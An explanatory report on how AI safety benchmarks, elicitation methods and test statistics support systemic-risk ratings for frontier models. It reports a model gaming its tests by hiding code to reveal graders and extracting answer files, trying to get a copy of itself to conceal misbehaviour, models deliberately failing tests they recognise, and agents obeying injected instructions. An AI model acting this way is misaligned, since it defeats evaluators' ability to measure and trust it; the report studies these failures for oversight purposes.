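"Moderate-High" also needs some caution. All six benchmarks run in isolated test environments. Five measure only unsafe behaviour, not how well the agent does ordinary work, so an agent that refuses everything, or isn't capable enough to do harm, can look safe. Results can also depend on small details. In one of the six, removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the agent's overseers do not share) from 59% to 3%.

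The ratings do not depend only on the number of benchmarks, since tool misuse is rated "High" and prompt injection "Moderate" with five each. The first author initially assigned the benchmarks to risks. Language models then checked these assignments and suggested no change in 99.1% of cases, but Li and colleagues say this check does not replace a second human rater.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the resulting safety rankings (Kendall's *W* = 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover three different risks, and a model that refuses to help criminals may still be easy to trick.

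More troubling, two benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, gave opposite results. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for the attack in every case on AgentDojo and in no case on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo result by saying that very capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. They note that model rankings were similar across most of the benchmark's simulated workplaces, but a scoring fault common to all the workplaces would produce the same consistency. Whichever test is more accurate, a provider that cited only InjecAgent would record a much lower risk level than one that cited only AgentDojo.

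### From a benchmark to a risk rating

The Systemic Risk Index turns benchmark results into ratings for the Code's four risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and published the scores on a dashboard. Because the Code's risks are broad and benchmarks are narrow, they used the MIT Risk Repository catalogue to link each benchmark to a harm and each harm to a risk.

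SocialHarmBench, a set of requests for harmful social and political content, illustrates such a link. One item asks for an AI system that spreads coordinated propaganda to deepen divisions over gender and weaken feminist movements. The mapping study does not list the harm assigned to each benchmark, but for this item it is presumably divisive propaganda, which falls under the risk of harmful manipulation.

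The team then tests variations of the item by rewording the request, changing its tone, reframing it, asking the model to reconsider its answer, and placing it in an invented workplace scenario. Llama 4 Maverick refused the original request but agreed to help when it came from a supposed government consultant.

The link is weaker than the rating suggests, because the item measures whether the model agrees to help, not whether the propaganda would change anyone's mind. The scenario's opening instructions also tell the model to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints", so the result partly measures how well the model resists a jailbreak. A human rater compared 96 altered items with their originals without being told which was which. The rater judged that 83% of the altered items tested the same harm as the originals, but only 67% of those on manipulation did.

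Combining several benchmarks into one score hides further differences. On the dashboard, Google's models score 97.2 out of 100 on the CBRN items from HarmBench, where higher is safer, and 24.6 on SOSBench, whose prompts request more specific help. Their overall CBRN score is the average, 60.9, which is far from both results. The loss-of-control score comes from a single benchmark of multiple-choice questions about a model's stated preferences for power, resources or survival. It does not test whether the model could evade oversight or copy itself, so the gaps that Bench-2-CoP found remain here too.

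#### Average and worst-case scores

Dashboard users can switch between an average and a worst-case score. To get the worst-case score, the team takes a model's lowest score on any altered version of each item and averages these minimums over all items. The worst-case score is lower than the average by 14.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 36.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, with the other models in between. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have almost the same average, 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3.

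Part of this fall is arithmetic. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of five versions of an item, independently. Its average score is 90%, but it passes all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, so its worst-case score is 31 points lower even though no version is harder than another. Adding more versions would lower it further, so worst-case scores from studies with different numbers of versions are not comparable. The worst case is still more relevant to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works. For accidental harm to ordinary users, the average is probably more informative.

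The dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's general capability counts against it. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the combined score is

*s*¹⁻ʷ × (100 − *c*)ʷ.

Suppose a capable model has *s* = 90 and *c* = 53, and a weaker one has *s* = 60 and *c* = 20. The capable model leads by 90 to 60 at *w* = 0 but trails by 65 to 69 at *w* = 0.5. A register that cites such a score needs to state the weight and whether the score is an average or a worst case.

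Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate statements about it. Twenty agreed that they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said the same about what it does not represent. Twelve said they could tell a missing measurement from a poor result. The participants were a convenience sample and rated their own understanding, so their actual understanding may have been worse. If almost half the readers of a tool built for transparency are unsure what a gap means, a blank field in a risk register is likely to cause similar confusion.

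### How to mark an entry that has no test

Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark state which risks it leaves out, which only 72 of their 210 did. The same practice would help in a risk register. A provider should never leave the test field blank or enter a zero, because readers can take either to mean that the risk is low. It should also keep a missing test apart from a null result. Four marks would cover most cases:

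| Mark | When to use it | What the entry should add |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test | A test measures this component of the risk | Result, model version, method and date |
| Indirect test only | The test measures something related, such as hallucination for an entry on manipulation | What the test leaves out |
| Test available, not run | A suitable test exists, but the provider has not used it | The reason and a date for running it |
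| No test found | A search found nothing suitable | Where and when the provider searched, and what a suitable test would need to measure |

Each component of a risk should have its own mark, since a single mark for the whole entry can hide gaps. In Bench-2-CoP, loss of control has seven components, four of which have at least one question. An average score over those four would conceal the three with none: evading oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research. It is better to write "four of seven components are tested, mostly indirectly" next to the score. The provider should also mark any test that has become too easy or turned out to be faulty, as a later section discusses.

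An untested component still needs a risk estimate, from sources such as past incidents or expert judgement, and the estimate should have a wider range because there is no test. In the earlier hypothetical example, criminals attempt 100 attacks a year and the provider tolerates 0.1 added successful attacks a year. Suppose no test exists and experts think the model adds between 0 and 4 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success. With safeguards that block 95% of the model's help, it adds between 0 and 0.2 successful attacks a year. The upper end is twice the tolerance, so the provider cannot record the risk as acceptable on this evidence. It can commission a test that might narrow the range, or strengthen its safeguards to block 97.5% of the help, which would meet the tolerance even if the model adds 4 percentage points.

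## What test results can prove in theory

When a provider has a test for part of a risk, it must decide what it can write in the entry based on the result. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes "inability arguments", which infer from failed capability tests that a model cannot cause catastrophic harm, as the main support for safety cases up to that time. The claim that a model cannot cause such harm is much harder to support than a claim that it can do something.

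### Why a score is a lower bound

Let *s(e)* be the average score a model would reach on a task over many runs with elicitation method *e*. The model's capability *C* is the best score over the set *E* of all possible methods:

*C = max s(e) for e in E*.

Testers try only a smaller set *T* of these methods. The best score in part of a set cannot exceed the best score in the whole set, so

*max s(e) for e in T ≤ C*.

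Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with plain prompts, 45% with software tools and 70% after fine-tuning. Testers who try only prompts and tools will show that the model can solve at least 45% of the tasks, but they can't tell from this result that fine-tuning would add another 25 points. This difference is called the elicitation gap, and the next section gives measurements of it.

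Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have fully elicited a capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that there is always some way to improve a score, so it is unclear when testers have done enough. Testers can partly check this by plotting the score against the computing budget. If the curve is still rising when testing stops, the score is a lower bound, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. A flat curve is more reassuring, although a different method might still raise the score.

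The inequality holds for average scores, but a score from a limited number of runs can be high by luck. If ten methods each solve 45% of tasks on average and testers try each on 20 tasks, the best of the ten will typically score about 60%. Testers should therefore run the winning method again on new tasks before recording its score.

For misuse, testers need to cover only the methods within reach of the people in the risk model. If they try everything a novice could try, and do it at least as well, their best score is an upper bound on what the novice can get from the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current evaluations very probably miss important methods. They think testers can match amateurs more easily than states. Testers also lose their advantage if attackers obtain the model's weights, because the attackers can then fine-tune the model themselves. The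 upper bound does not apply to a model that acts against its overseers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no tester brought out.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe with respect to that risk, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. This view seems to contradict the argument above, but the two are compatible if the tested ability is necessary for the harm and much easier than causing it. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about a pathogen, even with strong elicitation, is unlikely to guide anyone through making it. Righetti's inference therefore still depends on good elicitation, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt.

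### One success and many clean trials

A single success proves that a model has a capability, unless the success is a false positive. A scoring program may count nonsense as a working exploit, the solution may have been in the training data, or a tester may have given a decisive hint. Once specialists have ruled out such errors, the provider can act without knowing how often the model succeeds. In an example from *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), one verified case of a model providing usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting access.

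A null result needs arithmetic. Suppose each trial produces a harmful output with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* trials are then clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* at 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a model with this rate would pass cleanly at most 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*, so *n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)*.

For *p* = 0.1, the chance of a clean run is 5.2% after 28 trials and 4.7% after 29, so testers need 29 trials to bring it below 5%. They need 299 for *p* = 0.01 and 2,995 for *p* = 0.001. For small *p*, the required number is about *n* = 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

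Testers can also use the formula to calculate an upper bound on the rate after *n* clean trials. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or 0.57% for 520 trials. The lower bound is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes for the standard exact method, so testers cannot tell from this result whether a model never produces the output or does so once in 200 prompts.

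*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for linking evidence to deployment decisions, requires testers to choose the maximum tolerable rate before the test. This prevents a provider from running as many prompts as its budget allows and then adopting the resulting bound as its standard. Testers must also decide in advance how many failures they will accept. To rule out a rate of 1% while allowing one harmful output, they need 473 trials, compared with 299 if they allow none. Repeating a failed test until it comes out clean is worse, because a model with a true rate of 1% passes 299 trials cleanly about 5% of the time but has about a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten tries.

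A small rate per prompt can still matter. A provider that has ruled out a rate of 0.1% or higher could see up to 1,000 harmful outputs in a million requests of the tested kind. If the rate is just under 0.1%, an attacker who tries 693 times has about an even chance of success, again assuming independent tries.

For tasks with several steps, the risk from repeated attempts also depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published test by Phuong and colleagues, who had divided a task into four milestones and started two early Gemini models ten times at each. Every run failed. Each model's 40 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as about 8.8% at every milestone, at 97.5% confidence. At that rate, a model that returns to the start after each failure has about a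 6 in 100,000 chance per run of passing all four milestones in a row. Its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. If the model keeps every milestone it has reached, the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. Anyone citing such a test in a risk entry should therefore state whether an attacker can save progress.

### Likelihood ratios

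The likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change a provider's belief that a model is unsafe, which a bound on the rate does not. It is the probability of the observed result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the risk is acceptable.

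*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The unsafe model in the comparison has twice the harm rate of the acceptable one. The last column below shows the updated probability after each result for someone who began at 50%.

| Rates compared | Result in 520 prompts | Chance if unsafe | Chance if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "unsafe" afterwards |
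|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 against 0.0005 | No harmful output | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.001 against 0.0005 | One harmful output | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 | 61% |
| 0.01 against 0.005 | No harmful output | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.01 against 0.005 | One harmful output | 2.8% | 19.3% | 0.15 | 13% |

At the low rates, both results are weak evidence, though the single harmful output is the stronger of the two. It multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.3. At the higher rates, a clean result is stronger evidence and divides the odds by about 14. One harmful output also favours the safer model there, because an unsafe model would produce about five on average. Kaur's finding that a clean result can outweigh an observed failure therefore compares two reassuring results in this case, and it does not mean that a clean benchmark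 cancels out a verified dangerous output.

Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts would change the odds by a given factor. A tenfold change takes 458 prompts at an unsafe rate of 0.01, 4,602 at 0.001 and 46,049 at 0.0001. A provider that starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold change, which takes 915, 9,204 or 92,097 prompts at those rates. If no one can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds for unsafe rates below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that developers should support claims about such rare harms with other evidence instead of larger benchmarks, but does not claim that help with biological weapons, for instance, is this rare.

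Importance sampling may get round part of this limit. The method draws outputs from an altered model that produces the rare event more often, then weights each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs from far fewer samples. The method helps with rare answers to known prompts, but not with dangerous prompts that nobody thought to include.

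Whether a model can produce an output is a separate question from how often it does. Let *d* be the chance that the testing yields a confirmed success if the model is capable, and *ε* the chance of a false success if it is not. A success then has a likelihood ratio of *d/ε*, and a null result has one of (1 − *d*)/(1 − *ε*). Kaur gives these ratios as 1/*ε* and about 1, but they cannot both hold for the same test, since the first assumes that *d* is close to 1 and the second that it is close to 0. With *d* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.001, a success has a ratio of 50 and a null result one of 0.95. So even after this correction, a success is much stronger evidence than a null result when false successes are much rarer than real ones. If better testing raised *d* to 0.95, a null result would have a ratio of 0.05, which is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

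### Attacks that work on every model

The same reasoning applies to red teaming. If an attack method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, a success and a failure both have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither helps the provider determine which kind of model it has. This can happen if the scorer counts every detailed answer about chemistry as harmful, or if the attack draws out only textbook facts. An output that specialists confirm is dangerous is evidence that the model is unsafe, because acceptable models would produce such outputs much less often.

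If the method instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. A fixed benchmark with the low rates in the table would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. With success rates of 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns divide the odds by only about 7.6. Kaur made up these rates for illustration. In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use measurement theory to reach a related conclusion, that attack success rates often do not support claims about which system is safer.

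A provider can estimate the 90% figure with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If the red team can't elicit the capability from the reference model, its failure to do so with the new model is weak evidence. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the testing procedure succeeds on them. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, since someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. A cautious provider can use the highest plausible value, which makes a failed campaign weaker evidence that the new model is acceptable.

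Each campaign counts as one trial. When an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, the prompts are not independent, so the sample-size formula above does not apply to them.

### When the assumptions fail

The sample sizes and likelihood ratios assume that trials are independent, test inputs resemble real ones, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

Benchmark prompts are often rewordings of a few templates, so a model that refuses one prompt is likely to refuse others from the same template. With families of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. A provider that ignores this will report an upper bound on the failure rate that is too low. Sampling the same prompt several times raises a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts with five answers each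 and reported four prompts with a harmful answer. Kaur notes that this gives a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per answer, which matters more to users.

Hidden common causes can produce larger errors. Suppose, following an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, that a task has two steps, and that in 5% of campaigns some circumstance makes every attempt at both steps succeed, while in the rest every attempt fails. Testing each step separately and multiplying the results gives an estimated success rate of 0.25%, but the true rate is 5%.

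If real inputs differ from those in the test, a clean result bounds the harm rate only for inputs like those tested. Suppose 299 clean trials represent 90% of real requests, and the remaining 10% are in a language nobody tested. The overall harm rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks may still be good tests of misuse, because attackers do not write like ordinary users either. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

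Null results are least reliable when a model behaves differently under test. For example, a model might behave badly only when a certain cue is present, and that cue might appear in half of real requests but in only 1 in 10,000 test inputs. In 2,995 trials, testers would have a 74% chance of never meeting the cue. They would then report a harm rate below 0.1% when the real rate is 50%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that testers who see only inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk in such cases if the expected number of cues in the test stays small. A model that recognises tests and deliberately fails them causes the same error, and a positive control will not reveal it if the reference model does not do this. Successes are still valid, because a model cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks.

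Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and no substantive published reply seems to have appeared. The arithmetic is easy to check and rests on a result about zero observed events that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published for medicine in 1983. Srivastava's sample sizes match Kaur's because they come from the same formula, so they do not confirm that the formula's assumptions hold for AI models. The harm rates are the weakest part of the paper because Kaur took them from sparse published estimates, and the paper warns that some of the calculated percentages depend on them.

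### Wording for a risk entry

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that does not state how the capability was elicited is only a claim about a test setup. An entry should therefore record the computing budget along with the model version, method and date. Srivastava also gives each claim a status. A claim about a rate is "supported" only if the upper bound on the rate is at or below a threshold chosen before the test, "refuted" if the evidence shows a violation, and "unresolved" otherwise. If the threshold is 0.1%, 520 prompts without a failure leave the claim unresolved because the upper bound is 0.57%.

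| Result | Wording for the entry | Claim to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | "The model completed the task with these tools. Two specialists confirmed the result." | "The model often does this" |
| Unverified success | "The scorer flagged one output. Specialists have not checked it yet." | "The model has the capability" |
| Score on a set of tasks | "The model solved 45% of the tasks with this method and budget. This is a lower bound, and the score was still rising when testing stopped." | "The model can solve 45% of such tasks" |
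| No harmful output | "0 of 520 prompts gave a harmful output. For independent prompts like these, the rate is below 0.57% at 95% confidence." | "The model does not do this" |
| Some harmful outputs | "4 of 328 prompts gave a harmful output (95% interval: 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts)." | "About 1% of answers to users are harmful" |
| Failed red-team campaigns, with a positive control | "Three separate campaigns found nothing. The same method succeeded in 9 of 10 campaigns against a model known to have the capability." | "Attackers cannot get this from the model" |
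| Failed red-team campaigns, without a control | "Three campaigns found nothing. Nobody has measured how often this method finds the capability when it is present." | "Red teaming shows that the risk is low" |

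## Experiments on how much testing method changes the result

A test score is a lower bound on the model's capability, so a provider needs to estimate how much a better testing method would raise it. Researchers can measure this by testing the same model with different tools, prompts, computing budgets or ways of counting successes. The difference between two scores shows part of the elicitation gap.

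### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gathered published results on techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as better prompts or access to a web browser. Because the original studies used different benchmarks, they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a certain score with a technique, and an unaided model would need *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′/C*.

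One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computation. The fine-tuning therefore improved performance as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have, and it took about 0.1% of the computation used in the original training. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For GPT-4, whose training computation cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000, which many more organisations can afford.

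Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. Fine-tuning on examples of people following instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following and none on many other language benchmarks. A provider therefore can't add a typical gain from this study to a score on hacking or biology. Results in a dangerous field are more useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2024 result in which Glazunov and Brand improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques.

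### Larger budgets on cyber tasks

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model may use in one attempt. For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular raised the caps on their private hacking tests, AISI to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular to 1,000 turns. They tested models released before and during November 2025.

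Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, and older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the gain per doubling is constant, each doubling adds about 5.4 points, and reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

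A time horizon expresses such results as a length of task. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore does not mean that the model works for 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first estimate how long an expert takes on each task and then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

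*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)*,

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* = 1 and *h* = 12 hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3 hours. Horizons at 50% and 80% are therefore not interchangeable.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the 80% horizon at the frontier on cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget grows from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

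The direction of this effect is more certain than the 14-hour figure. UK AISI wrote in May that the longest task in its cyber suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably extends the fitted curve beyond the data. It also reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks almost every time with only 2.5 million tokens, so the 2-hour figure may describe the general trend and not these two models.

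### Seven benchmarks under one procedure

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the pattern holds outside cybersecurity. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added existing results from two cyber tests at AISI. In the main experiment, each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model was told after every submission whether its answer was right (or how many points it had earned), and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved.

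The team raised the token budgets to 5–30 million and let models submit up to 999 answers. When a run became too long for a model's working memory, the model summarised its earlier steps and carried on (compaction). The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Budget: usual → tested (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from further submissions |
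|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

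The two gains overlap and should not be added together. The FrontierMath figure is also rough, because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied by about as much as its average. The small gain on TerminalBench depends on its starting point. AISI reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. If a provider writes that "extra budget made no difference", the entry therefore needs to state both the original and the increased budget.

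Allowing more submissions raised success rates on every benchmark, even HealthBench, where extra tokens added almost nothing. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they were not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, since models sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

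The appropriate way to count successes depends on the risk model. An attacker trying to break into a server finds out at once whether an attempt worked, so the success rate with feedback and many tries is a fair measure. A novice asking for laboratory instructions may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, in which case that rate overstates how much the model helps.

A performance curve that flattens as the token budget grows also needs careful interpretation. On the simulated network attack, two of the five models stopped improving before the 100 million token limit, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the ability to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. All ten models tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues did not change the models'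 weights, so these results do not show what fine-tuning would add.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets because they solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. Old and new models are therefore likely to look most alike on a small budget. This weakens the comparison behind the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, which relies on lightweight benchmarks.

### One model under two harnesses

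A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, gives it tools and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, showed in 2026 how much a harness can matter. Its scores compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people need.

The usual harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of long histories. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it uses the same settings in its own products.

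ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then ran both kinds of harness on private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% under the standard harness, in which a model chooses notes to carry forward, and 99.9% under one that kept its reasoning and used compaction. The higher score cost about $19,000 and the lower one about $26,000, so better elicitation need not be more expensive. The two scores came from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the difference. At the maximum setting the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and with reasoning turned off they were 35.2% and 96.7%.

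ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, which suits comparisons between models. The other score shows what a model can do with features its maker designed for it. That score is usually the relevant one for a risk entry on misuse, since anyone who builds on OpenAI's service can turn those features on. The two scores are easy to mix up, though. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

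Harness changes do not always help. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that on another set of open mathematical problems, neither letting an agent delegate work to copies of itself nor giving it a library of papers improved accuracy over a basic agent.

### A fixed budget and all attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark contains 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In the official run, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

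Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also tested Astra less systematically, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Astra solved five problems across all attempts. The computing cost rose from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000, or from about $10,000 to $44,000 per solved problem.

Astra solved the two problems from the official run in every attempt, at costs between $47 and $271. It solved the other three in only some attempts, and every solution cost more than $300 (the cheapest was $363), so repeating the official run at the same limit would probably not have found them. Epoch excludes these three from Astra's benchmark score of 3%, which is right for ranking models under equal conditions, but five solved problems is the better lower bound for an entry on what Astra can do.

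Both figures may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a correct argument counts only once the model has written it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The 12 extra solutions do not measure Astra's elicitation gap, because other people and models contributed.

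### How the scoring of cheating changed a time horizon

Testers can also change a result without running the model again. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

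METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the time horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding these attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and would bias the estimate upwards if the model cheated mainly on tasks it could not solve. Counting them as successes credits the model with software skills it did not show. The model did carry out the exploits, though, so a risk entry on cyberattacks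 or loss of control should record them as separate evidence.

METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

Sol's result also exceeded what the tests could measure reliably. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and for Claude Mythos Preview it could report only "at least 16 hours". Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR cannot determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, even with a larger budget. The choice of tasks and testing software also affects estimates below this limit. When METR (2026) changed both in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

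### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test and deliberately fails it produces a misleading null result. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour. If a later model showed much less of it, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Testing before release cannot settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Larger token budgets do not solve deliberate failure either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends active elicitation, including fine-tuning, partly to check that a model is not failing tests it could pass.

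### How much elicitation is enough

In the same paper, Google DeepMind defines elicitation as sufficient when testers find the score that "a motivated bad actor" could probably reach with fine-tuning, better prompts or more computing power. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker would, but Google DeepMind calls this "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". It leaves the right amount of effort as an open question.

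One reason to stop there is that specialists who spend another month improving a harness cannot spend that month testing safeguards. Extra elicitation can also lead a provider to restrict a model because of an ability that nobody outside the company could elicit. The EU Code treats the attacker's skill as a minimum and also requires state-of-the-art methods, so it can require more elicitation than Google DeepMind considers useful.

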